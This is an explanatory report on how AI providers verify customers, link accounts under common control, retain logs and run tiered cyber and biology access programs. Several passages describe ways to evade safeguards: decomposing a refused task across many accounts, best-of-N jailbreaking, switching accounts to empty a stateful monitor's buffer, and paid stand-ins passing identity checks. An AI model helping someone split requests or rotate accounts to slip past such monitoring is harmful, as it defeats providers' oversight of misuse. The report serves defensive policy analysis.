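# How AI providers detect misuse across accounts: identity verification, account linking and their limits

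## What a provider can see, and why one user can look like many

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train large language models and sell access to them. Customers use a chat application or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API). The companies forbid some uses, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and enforce these rules mainly by refusing requests, limiting how much a customer can send and closing accounts. These measures act on accounts, but the provider usually can't see the person or group directing an account, its controller, and one controller can hold thousands of accounts. Providers try to address this by verifying who their customers are, linking accounts that share a controller and examining activity across accounts.

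### Accounts, keys and logs

An account is the unit that a provider can log, limit and ban. It may be one person's login or an organization's customer record, with its own members, billing and settings. Organizations often divide their accounts further, into projects at OpenAI or workspaces at Anthropic, each with its own data settings. Software sends an API key with every request, a secret string that the provider uses to identify which organization to bill. Anyone who has the key can use it, so the provider can't distinguish a thief with a copied key from the customer by the key alone. A session is a series of connected exchanges, such as one conversation, and a log is the provider's stored record of what was sent and received.

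OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may hold prompts, responses and metadata derived from them, such as the outputs of classifiers (programs that rate text for signs of prohibited use). The company also holds account information, billing records, usage statistics and support requests, which it calls system data. System data matters most when prompts are missing, because a provider that has promised not to store them still knows who pays and how much they use.

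AI providers routinely identify accounts and trace their requests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the moment of use, rates "authenticated account identity and request tracing" as currently deployable, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock all have some version in production. Ansari says the mechanism falls short of full know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a requirement taken from banking to identify customers, assess their risk and keep monitoring them. The survey also rates each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, defined by four roles and three levels of capability. It rates identity and tracing as adequate against two, partial against two and inadequate against two; the other six did not apply. One author assigned these ratings, and a second rater checked seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed exactly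 on five, so the survey is more useful for its list of mechanisms than for its ratings.

### One request, one account, many accounts

The simplest safeguard checks each request separately and keeps no record of it. This works when the harm is visible in the request, but often it isn't. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

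Catching that requires a monitor that keeps a record of the account's past activity. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) describe such a defence, which they call stateful. It stores a user's past queries and responses in a buffer and blocks the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse. The defence relies on tracking each user under a stable account or identifier. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a user can escape it by moving to a new account, which starts with an empty buffer.

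A cross-account monitor judges a request together with related requests from other accounts, so it must first decide which requests are related. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of grouping requests. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect through account details, timing, routing or other metadata. An access coalition is a set of requests whose answers all reach one party. The harm depends on the access coalition, but the provider observes linkable groups, and the two may not match. One party may collect answers through many groups that the provider cannot connect, and one group may serve several parties, as when an office shares a login.

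### Three routes to the same model

A model's developer sees more about customers who sign up with it directly than about those who come by any other route. It sees their account and payment details, where each request comes from, and the prompts and answers for as long as it keeps them. According to Ansari, Anthropic's privacy policy also provides for collecting identity documents and biometric data in defined circumstances.

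Many businesses instead reach the same models through a cloud platform where they already have an account and billing. What the developer sees then depends on who runs the service. Anthropic's *API and data retention* distinguishes these services by their data processor, the party that handles data on the customer's behalf. Anthropic is the processor for Claude Platform on AWS, Claude in Microsoft Foundry and the Google Cloud version that Anthropic manages. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google Cloud version that Google manages, the cloud company is the processor, and retained prompts stay in its environment. According to Ansari, Amazon's access-management system also identifies each Bedrock customer, and a separate Amazon service keeps the audit log.

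Microsoft has sold OpenAI's models on terms similar to Bedrock's. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee answering a customer on a public forum in February 2025, wrote in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* that Azure keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse and that OpenAI cannot access them. The contract terms may have changed since. If a controller has one account with the developer and another with a cloud company, each company stores only some of the prompts.

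The third route is through a reseller, which passes its customers' requests to a provider through its own accounts. The provider sees the reseller's name, billing details and key, and prompts that may come from hundreds of unrelated people. Only the reseller can know who they are. This creates the opposite error, in which many users look like one.

An ordinary software company that builds a product on the API looks the same to the provider, and Anthropic has a partial remedy. Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes an interface that lets a platform register its end customers and identify which customer each request is for. A profile can represent either an individual user of the platform's product or a company to which the platform resells Claude. Profiles contain metadata but no prompts. The system depends on platforms to report truthfully, and an unauthorized reseller has a strong incentive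 not to register its customers.

### What stays in the logs, and for how long

A provider can connect only those requests of which it still has some record. Zero data retention (ZDR) is an arrangement, open to approved business customers, under which the provider does not store prompts and answers once it has returned the answer. These were the main terms in late 2026:

| Arrangement | Content the provider keeps | Period |
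|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | Prompts, responses and classifier outputs in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days, longer if the law or protection from harm requires it |
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention | None in abuse-monitoring logs, apart from images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | No fixed period for those images |
| Anthropic API, default | None, unless a particular feature needs storage | Varies by feature |
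| Anthropic, Covered Models (its most capable) | Prompts and outputs | 30 days |
| Anthropic, flagged sessions under any arrangement | Inputs and outputs | Up to 2 years |

Anthropic has changed at least the wording of its default retention policy. In the June 2026 version of *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company committed to deleting API inputs and outputs within 30 days. Its newer developer documentation, which the table follows, says content is not retained by default. Google's retention periods are longer. Ansari, using documentation from May 2026, reports 90 days for standard abuse monitoring on Vertex AI and 60 days under a special addendum for designated models.

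Even under zero retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. For its Slack application, Anthropic's *Data retention policy* allows it to keep the scores of flagged prompts for up to seven years. A provider may therefore know that an account triggered a classifier several times without having the text that triggered it. Retention settings can also differ within one customer. Anthropic enables zero retention for each organization separately and lets a customer turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace, while OpenAI allows different settings for different projects.

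Anthropic narrowed zero retention on June 9, 2026, when it began to require 30 days of data storage for Covered Models on every platform that offers them. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks can be detected only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. The company says its classifiers also need to look across many requests to detect espionage and extortion campaigns. Anthropic expected customers to dislike the rule, and it acknowledged "real risks to our business success" in a risk report quoted by Axios.

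OpenAI took a different approach on August 19. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged that the company's existing safety systems for zero-retention customers evaluated each interaction individually, and previewed a replacement, Private Safety Processing. Content is stored on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems read across related interactions and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a fairly similar design. Logs are kept in the customer's own cloud account, automated systems analyze a rolling window of traffic, and flags go to the customer's staff.

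OpenAI's documentation reserves its right to withdraw zero retention from specific customers for particular models after written notice. Its staff may then read content that classifiers flag if OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Both designs should help with misuse inside one customer's traffic, including the use of stolen credentials, which Anthropic says it has seen. Neither announcement explains how anyone would detect a pattern split between two unrelated customers when each holds its own logs under its own keys.

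### Sybil accounts and Douceur's result

Sybil accounts look independent but have one controller. The name comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a short 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks. Such networks spread data or computation over several machines to limit the harm one dishonest machine can do, but this protection fails if several of the machines are really the same one. Douceur distinguishes the entity, the actual participant, from the identity, the lasting label it presents to others. A participant who knows the others only through messages needs a way to tell whether two identities belong to two entities.

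A participant has three possible sources of evidence that two identities are distinct: a trusted agency, its own tests, or the word of other participants. Without a trusted agency, its own tests can show that two identities are distinct only by requiring something that one entity could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one machine needs for one. The tests must also be easy enough for the weakest legitimate participant to pass. Douceur's first lemma is that an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can therefore present ρ identities, so a thousand times the computing power allows a thousand identities. The second lemma is that the number of identities has no limit unless all the tests run at the same moment, because the attacker can pass one test and reuse the same resources for the next.

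Vouching does not stop attackers from obtaining multiple identities. If a participant accepts any newcomer for whom *q* accepted identities vouch, attackers who have got *q* identities accepted can vouch for as many more as they like. Even a single attacker with minimal resources can obtain |C|/*q* identities, rounded down, if the |C| honest participants do not coordinate when they run their tests. With 1,000 honest participants and a *q* of 50, that is 20 identities.

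Without a logically central authority to certify identities, a network can stop one party from posing as many only if participants have nearly equal resources, the network validates all identities simultaneously, and it requires more vouchers for each identity than there are faulty participants. Douceur holds that no large system can justify or achieve these conditions, so one party can always present many identities when no such authority exists.

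Unlike a peer-to-peer network, an AI provider is a central party that issues the accounts and may ask for a passport or a company registration first. But it still can't tell that identities are distinct unless somebody certifies them or each new one requires something that an attacker cannot easily multiply. A free e-mail address meets neither condition. Douceur's second lemma also fits the business of selling accounts well, because customers sign up one after another and an attacker may be able to reuse the same evidence for a later account. Douceur also warns that a system can depend on outside authorities without its designers noticing. A network that tells its members apart by internet address depends on whoever allocates the addresses, and an unrelated technical change can take that support away. A provider that counts phone numbers or payment cards depends in the same way on telephone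 companies and banks.

### Misuse at three volumes

Decomposition splits a task that the model would refuse into parts that each look harmless. Two 2024 papers established the idea. Glukhov and colleagues (2024), as summarized by Sun and colleagues, formalized how forbidden information can leak through combinations of answers. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed that a weaker model can delegate benign-looking subtasks to a stronger model with better safeguards. In the second case, the attacker already has a weak model that refuses nothing, and uses the stronger model for the subtasks that the weak one can't do.

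Suppose the organizers of a baking contest run an assistant that refuses to give out the full recipe for the contest cake. One account asks how much butter goes with 200 grams of flour in a sponge, a second asks how long to beat egg whites, a third asks what oven temperature suits a deep tin, and a fourth asks how to stop a lemon glaze from running. No single answer reveals the recipe, but one person using all four accounts would have most of it. Four strangers baking different cakes could have sent the same questions in the same order, and the provider's logs would look the same in both cases.

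This takes so few requests that no limit on volume will catch it. Brown and colleagues allowed each attack twelve calls to the strong model per task. Sun and colleagues built 91 test tasks that need 365 pieces of functionality in total, about four each.

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another (here without the provider's permission), has the opposite profile. Each prompt may be unremarkable, but a training set needs many outputs, and the campaigns that came to light in 2026 involved millions of exchanges. Providers cap what one account can send, which pushes the operator to use many accounts, and activity on that scale gives an analyst far more to compare.

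A banned user who comes back may need only one account at a time and may send no more prompts than anyone else. To recognize them, the provider has to match the new account to its records of the closed one. The provider may delete ordinary prompts from its logs within 30 days. It can keep flagged prompts much longer, but that helps only if the earlier misuse triggered a classifier.

There are four broad views on how providers should respond. Some people think a provider should verify who its customers are before giving them access to its most capable models, because Douceur's result points to certification as the remedy. Others would rely less on identity documents than on the traces that accounts under common control leave behind, such as shared payment details and infrastructure, which a provider can use to link them. Supporters of cross-account monitoring want the provider to read related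 requests together even when they come from different accounts, because the requests may be harmful only in combination. Opponents of identity checks and cross-account surveillance reply that these measures expose or exclude many lawful users and may still miss adversaries who prepare for them.

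## The case for verifying customers

Identity verification checks that an account holder is a particular real person or a registered business. The case for it begins with Douceur's result that one party can always pose as many unless a central authority certifies identities. An AI provider can't certify identities from scratch, but it can ask for passports, company registrations and tax numbers, which governments already issue. This ties each account to something much harder to obtain in bulk than an e-mail address.

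Verifying customers makes accounts scarce. If a provider allows one account per person, someone who wants a thousand accounts needs a thousand people willing to show their documents and faces, or a thousand convincing forgeries. An honest customer is checked once, which usually takes under five minutes, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. The burden grows with the number of accounts, so it falls hardest on operations that need many, such as distillation. Limits on what each account may send also become, roughly, limits per person.

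Verification should also make bans last. A banned user loses very little if they can sign up again with a new e-mail address. If they have to show a passport again, the provider can recognize the passport or the face. This matters most with people who use one account at a time, because limits on volume don't affect them.

A provider that knows its customers can also offer access tiers, which are levels of model capability or relaxed safeguards open only to customers who have passed a given check. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is generally available, while Mythos is limited to customers in trusted access programs.

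### From banks to AI providers

The model for verifying customers is banking. Helton's *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* divides a bank's know-your-customer duties into three parts. Customer identification ties every account to a real identity before the bank opens it. Customer due diligence establishes what the customer's normal activity should look like, so that the bank can notice departures from it. Enhanced due diligence adds deeper review and continued monitoring for riskier customers. Identity verification covers only customer identification, so a bank that did nothing else would know little about its customers' money.

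Helton, who writes as a security practitioner, finds all three parts in Anthropic's program for cybersecurity customers. The comparison is loose on due diligence, which Helton equates with blocking potentially malicious commands, whereas a bank compares each customer's behavior with what it expects of that customer.

KYC entered AI policy as a proposal for cloud companies. In October 2023, Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed that the US government make sure cloud companies identify the customers who rent AI chips from them. They wanted the government to see who was developing the most advanced models, have warning of sudden advances, and close gaps in export controls. One gap was that a foreign customer who could not buy a restricted chip might still rent time on one remotely.

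In a later comment, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, Heim and Egan argued that renting out chips is easier to supervise than selling them. A cloud company already measures each customer's use of computing power for billing, and it can restrict or end the service at any stage. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) went further in *Governing Through the Cloud*, arguing that compute providers should have legal obligations and ethical responsibilities for the AI their customers develop and deploy. By then the US Commerce Department had proposed a customer-identification rule for cloud companies. The comment period closed that April, as Allison and Triolo (2024) reported in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*.

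Supporters of customer verification rules cite the case of Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, this was discovered only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. The case shows that no one with a duty to check for such use was doing so. It is weaker evidence that an identity check would have stopped the university, which might have rented the chips through someone else.

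BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, distinguishes between cloud companies checking AI developers and AI companies checking their users. The advantages that Heim and Egan saw in rented chips also apply to the second case, because a provider can measure the use of a model it hosts and cut off any account. But few customers rent enough chips to train an advanced model, so reviewing each of them carefully costs little compared with reviewing every user of a large AI company. OpenAI had some 800 million users in April 2025. AI providers have asked for identity documents at particular points, such as when a customer wants a restricted model, and have left most users unchecked.

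### What each check establishes

Verification usually starts with a document. OpenAI and Anthropic both require an original, physical, government-issued ID and refuse photocopies, screenshots and mobile driver's licenses. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* also requires the ID to be unexpired and to show a full name, a date of birth and a clear portrait. Requiring the physical ID makes it harder to pass with only a stolen picture of a passport. A genuine document proves that a government has recognized a person of that name, but not that it belongs to whoever presents it.

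For a live selfie, the applicant takes a photo with a phone or webcam, and the system compares the face with the portrait on the ID. A match indicates that the document's owner was in front of the camera at that moment. Both companies say they *may* ask for a selfie, so some applicants are evidently verified by the document alone.

The biggest gap in identity verification is that a verified person may be acting for someone else, even when the match is perfect. A junior employee or a paid stand-in can pass every check honestly and then hand over the login. The checks identify the account holder, who is usually also the person controlling the account, but the provider most needs to catch the cases where the two differ.

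A match also doesn't stop one person from verifying twenty accounts. To prevent that, the provider has to compare each applicant with earlier ones and enforce a limit. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that when OpenAI introduced organization verification in April 2025, one ID could verify one organization every 90 days. One person could therefore have verified about four organizations a year with one document, and more with both a passport and a driver's license. OpenAI's current rule limits each person, rather than each ID, to verifying one account or organization, with no time window, and repeated attempts may lead to a block. OpenAI doesn't explain how it would recognize someone who came back with a different document.

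To verify a business, OpenAI asks for its legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its address, and, if necessary, a tax or registration number. It also asks what the organization does and whether the applicant has authority to act for it. Reviewers may compare the answers with company registers or tax records. This can establish that the company exists and that the applicant may act for it, but it gives little evidence of whether the company does any real business and doesn't identify which employees will use the model.

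Sanctions screening compares names with government lists of people and organizations that companies may not deal with. OpenAI has used the identity verification company Persona to screen new users against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists, according to Biometric Update. A provider can apply this check to everybody at sign-up because it doesn't require a passport. A clean result means only that the name the user gave is not on a list. Ownership screening identifies a business customer's shareholders, and then the shareholders' own shareholders. It can reveal a foreign parent company if the ownership records are accurate and available.

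All of these findings can go out of date, because companies change hands, employees leave and thieves steal logins. OpenAI therefore sets continuing conditions on the special cybersecurity access it gives individuals. These users must have a paid plan, stricter account security and a hardware security key, which is a small device that holds a login credential nobody can copy. If a user turns off the security settings or no longer has a qualifying key registered, OpenAI withdraws approval and the user must verify their identity again. The key stops a thief who has only the password, but an owner can still lend someone both the account and the key.

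Rechecking customers can also correct the provider's own mistakes. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and invited their owners to reapply. It did not say how many accounts were affected, or whether the fault had approved anyone who should have failed.

### The rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud platforms

Developers who passed OpenAI's 2025 verification check gained access to its advanced models. The company said a small minority of developers intentionally broke its usage policies, and it wanted to reduce unsafe use while keeping those models available to the rest. It now has separate business and identity checks and requires one or both depending on the product; advertisers, for example, need only the business check. Customers who fail keep their existing access, so the check limits what they can add but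 does little to stop misuse of models they already use.

Anthropic introduced identity checks through Persona in April 2026. It may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. It can still ban users who pass, and the reasons it lists include repeated policy violations, signing up from an unsupported location and being under 18.

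Persona holds the ID images and selfies, and Anthropic can access them there, for instance to review an appeal. Persona must delete them within the limits set by Anthropic and the law, but Anthropic's explanation gives no retention period. A ban tied to a face or a document can last only as long as someone keeps a record to compare with new applicants, so a shorter period protects users' data but also lets banned users return sooner.

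Anthropic restricts Chinese-owned customers based on company ownership, not facial verification of individuals. Its terms already prohibited use from certain regions, but *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledged that companies from those regions kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic barred any organization more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever the organization operates. The ban also covers customers on third-party cloud platforms, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) noted that OpenAI's products were also unavailable within China.

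Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. On this view, a customer's intentions matter less than what a government could force it to do. A majority-ownership threshold is easy to state, but companies can get around it because a 49 percent stake can carry a great deal of influence. The threshold also excludes firms that have never misused anything.

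Cloud customers who want Anthropic's restricted cybersecurity access must also verify with Anthropic. Its *Cyber Verification Program* requires customers of AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry to open an Anthropic account and then run a command proving that they administer the cloud account. One Anthropic organization can link up to ten AWS accounts or Google Cloud projects. For this small group of customers, Anthropic can therefore see when accounts on several platforms belong together, which it could not otherwise do reliably.

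The platforms' own terms still apply. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, customers must accept an Advanced AI Safety Addendum and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. Anthropic requires human review of automated safety flags by default, but Amazon Bedrock does not yet support it, so Anthropic limits the program there to organizations exempt from its data-retention rules. AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* describes the model as a limited-access preview, subject to AWS's service terms and a separate license agreement for the model.

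### Why defenders might get more than other customers

Differential access means giving selected users stronger capabilities than everyone else, or the same capabilities sooner. The argument for it in cybersecurity starts from the fact that attackers and defenders ask for the same things. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a sample prompt for a tool that gets past the password prompts on a Mac and reads the browser's saved cookies. Either a thief or a tester hired by the computer's owner could send that prompt.

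A provider with a single rule for everybody has to either turn the tester away or help the thief. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders have run into high refusal rates as AI companies try to strike this balance. Better classifiers can't fully solve the problem, because the difference between the two is often not in the text. Verification supplies some of the missing information about who is asking and whether they have permission.

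OpenAI also argues that trusted defenders should have the best models first, because it expects attackers to use AI at unprecedented speed and scale as these capabilities spread. It says its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model trained for security work, to find two previously unknown vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. An attacker could have combined them to corrupt memory and escape one of V8's protective barriers. Google fixed the first after OpenAI reported it. OpenAI also counts more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of a popular operating system that could let an attacker gain extra privileges.

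These findings are good evidence that such a model is useful to defenders, but they don't show whether differential access leaves defenders ahead. That depends partly on how quickly anyone can fix 400 vulnerabilities, and on how soon attackers can get similar help from another company's model or one they run themselves. If attackers can get that help within months, the restriction gives defenders a head start of only months, as OpenAI acknowledges when it describes a narrowing "window". The head start is even shorter if access leaks through a verified customer.

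Verification also does nothing to stop a model from misbehaving on its own. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its users did not intend) as well as from misuse. It urges customers to run security work in isolated environments and to have an automated reviewer check risky actions before the model takes them.

### The cybersecurity tiers

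OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check and added further tiers in April, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported. The plan at that point, according to TestingCatalog, was to admit thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In August OpenAI reorganized the program into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic replaced a single level of access with three tiers in October. By late 2026 the two programs looked like this:

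| Tier | Who can apply | What it opens | Some conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, validation of vulnerabilities | Multi-factor login; API keys that expire within seven days, and none at all from December 15, 2026 |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing and development of attack tools | At most 75 users; background checks; devices that the organization controls |
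| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations | Testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | At most 25 users; review in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models for defensive work | Individuals need a paid plan and a hardware security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals on newer general models, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber | Separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber |

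The tiers differ a great deal in what they unlock. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them under standard safeguards and 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0 percent, up from 57.3 percent for its predecessor. This gap indicates that much depends on who gets access to Red. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and the test covers only the most sensitive kinds of work, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defense.

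An ID and a selfie are enough to identify an individual, but Anthropic also asks for evidence of the applicant's work for its higher tiers. An established testing firm can cite an industry accreditation or public credit for a vulnerability it found. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and two testers with recognized qualifications. It must also supply a client reference, test report or similar document from the past 12 months. These requirements address the weakness of company registers. Someone can register a hundred front companies quickly, but giving each one a year's history and qualified staff takes much more time and money.

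Anthropic also judges what a correctly identified customer might do, or be forced to do, which no document can settle. According to an October 2026 edition of its *Cyber Verification Program*, it weighs the laws an organization operates under, the risk that someone could divert the organization's access and the risk that a government could compel the organization to share it. It is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

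Several rules are meant to keep access with the people who passed verification. OpenAI prohibits Daybreak customers from reselling their access or building it into products for outsiders. Anthropic lets approved firms apply separately to offer a managed service, in which the firm's own staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work. It also bars long-lived API keys, which limits how long a stolen key stays useful. In the higher tiers, if an organization that uses the API exceeds its seat limit, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

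Providers continue to monitor and restrict customers after approving them. Anthropic requires everyone in its program, except organizations with an exemption, to accept data retention so that it can look for misuse. In every tier it prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. OpenAI's systems may still block an approved customer's request, slow it down or send it to a different model. OpenAI does not give approved customers zero data retention by default. An organization that has zero retention must set up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's monitoring system for such customers, before it can use GPT-6 Cyber through the API. It may then connect only from internet addresses on an approved list.

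### Access for biologists

In biology, too, useful and dangerous requests overlap, and providers rely more on institutions than on individuals. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, in April 2026. Its first customers included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). The company limited access to organizations that do legitimate research to improve human health and have strong security and governance.

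OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers, both for internal use only. Discovery covers everyday work like reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments. Research gives access to stronger models for work at the frontier of the field and requires a separate review. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, so customers who pass the more demanding review get more capability and less scrutiny. That is reasonable if the review predicts behavior well, but it makes errors in the review more harmful.

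OpenAI has another program for biologists who need only its general models. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The institution must maintain controls against misuse by its own staff, such as regular access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks. It must also name someone to oversee the access and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. The institution therefore shares the supervision with OpenAI, and it can observe its employees in ways OpenAI cannot. If the institution is honest, this also helps guard against a verified person acting for someone else.

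Anthropic has been more restrictive. When a request to Claude Fable 5 touches on virology, toxicology or molecular design, it goes to the less capable Opus 5 instead, and Anthropic accepted that this made Fable unusable for professional biology. Anthropic has been setting up a program with the US government to give life-sciences professionals access to its Mythos-class models, and has enrolled the first participants. The program was invitation-only as of September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

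An incident that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 supports the case for verification but also complicates it. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic found requests coming through a platform that served many life-sciences researchers, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The researchers had tried to hide the purpose of their work, and in biology that purpose is hard to detect from single requests. Anthropic would have learned more from knowing who the users were than it did from their prompts. But verifying the platform would not have identified its users, and users with genuine scientific posts might well have passed an identity check themselves.

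### Missing evidence of effect

OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect these checks to prevent all misuse, but that together with its other safeguards they "meaningfully reduce the risk of harm". It gives no figure for the reduction. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports in its program rules how many applicants it has refused, how many verified accounts it later banned, or how the rate of abuse changed after verification began. The available numbers describe planned enrollment and what the models will do for approved customers.

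If abuse of a model fell sharply after its provider began requiring ID, total harm would not necessarily have fallen. Would-be abusers might have given up, or they might have moved to a model without the requirement, perhaps at another company. Verified customers may also be monitored more closely than others, which would reveal more violations among them even if they behaved better. A provider could learn more by introducing the check for some existing customers before others and tracking abuse in both groups and on its unrestricted models. It would still not see what the people it turned away did elsewhere.

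## The case for linking accounts by traces of common control

Providers can link accounts by the traces they share without asking customers for anything, because they already have records such as card numbers, internet addresses and request times. The case for doing so is that it is hard to keep a large number of accounts separate. Someone who runs a thousand accounts needs a way to pay, machines to send requests from and software to manage the work, and buying a thousand of each costs far more than reusing a few.

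*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) argues that practical limits led attackers on Facebook and Instagram to run many accounts from a few machines over a short period. Attackers rented machines by the hour or hijacked other people's, which could go offline at any time, and their customers set deadlines, such as a certain number of likes within a certain number of days. This explanation was partly speculation, but the pattern was clear in the data. One group of 450 accounts that posted spam photos for diet pills used a small set of internet addresses for a week, while 450 ordinary accounts uploaded photos at scattered times from many more addresses.

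Linking can also catch accounts that would pass an identity check. When Facebook's security team reviewed a sample of the accounts used to promote malicious apps, 28.6 percent were fake. Attackers had taken over another 42.9 percent with malware and 21.4 percent by tricking their owners, so nearly two thirds belonged to real people who could have shown a passport at sign-up. Linking may also help with stolen API keys and paid stand-ins, because the traces come from whoever is using the account.

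Linking accounts does not always require reading what people write. *EVILCOHORT* (2015) describes a system, tested on a webmail service and four social networks, that found accounts run by botnets (networks of hijacked computers) even when the accounts posted nothing malicious. An AI provider could still look for links between customers with zero data retention by comparing their billing and usage records.

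### Kinds of trace and their innocent causes

Every trace that accounts leave when they have one controller can also arise without one:

| Trace | What accounts with one controller may share | An innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A card, bank account or billing address | A family, employer or university that pays for several people |
| Network | An internet address or a range of neighboring addresses | A campus, a mobile carrier or a virtual private network |
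| Device | Browser cookies, or an unusual mix of hardware and software settings | A library computer, or office laptops with identical settings |
| Registration pattern | Sign-ups minutes apart, with similar names or e-mail addresses, as when a script creates accounts in bulk | A class or workshop where everybody signs up together |
| Timing | Bursts and pauses that coincide | Office hours, or programs that run on the hour |
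| Request metadata | The same software version, settings or user labels | A popular tool that sends identical details for all its users |
| Prompt template | The same fixed text with a few words changed | A published prompt, or a product that adds its own instructions |

Anthropic used several of these traces together, including shared payment methods, coordinated timing and request metadata, in the distillation cases it reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

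Network traces are easy to collect, but they are also easy to overrate as evidence. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed explain that a single IPv4 address, the older and still common type, may now stand for hundreds or even thousands of people because carriers put many customers behind each one. Cao, Yang and colleagues examined one day of Facebook logins and found that most addresses had fewer than 100 users, but a few had more than 100,000. A match on one of those busy addresses is almost worthless, but it is strong evidence if only three accounts have ever used the address. Payment cards are more reliable because strangers rarely share one.

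A correct link still doesn't establish misuse. A company may keep one account for testing and another for its live product, and a consultant may open a new one for each client.

### How much each trace counts

Statisticians worked out how to weigh such evidence long before AI accounts existed. Fellegi and Sunter's *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969) describes a method for deciding whether two records in different government files belong to the same person, given that names can be misspelled and people move house. For each characteristic, the method compares *m*, how often it agrees when two records belong to the same person, with *u*, how often it agrees when they don't. Measured in bits, an agreement adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the pair's score, and each bit doubles the odds of a match. A disagreement usually subtracts something, and missing information counts as zero. Agreement on a rare value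 counts for more, so two records that share an unusual surname get a higher score than two Smiths.

Fellegi and Sunter set limits on how often their rule could make each kind of error. Many later users also start from a prior, the odds of a match before they look at any characteristic. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the UK Ministry of Justice's free record-linkage software Splink, expresses the prior in the same units as the score and adds the two together.

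The prior matters a great deal when a provider looks for a small ring among many customers. Suppose one controller runs 1,000 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts and all the other accounts are independent. Only 499,500 of the roughly 500 billion possible pairs of accounts lie inside the ring, so the odds that a random pair has one controller are about one in a million, or -20 bits. The table shows what happens as the provider keeps only the pairs that agree on one more trace each time.

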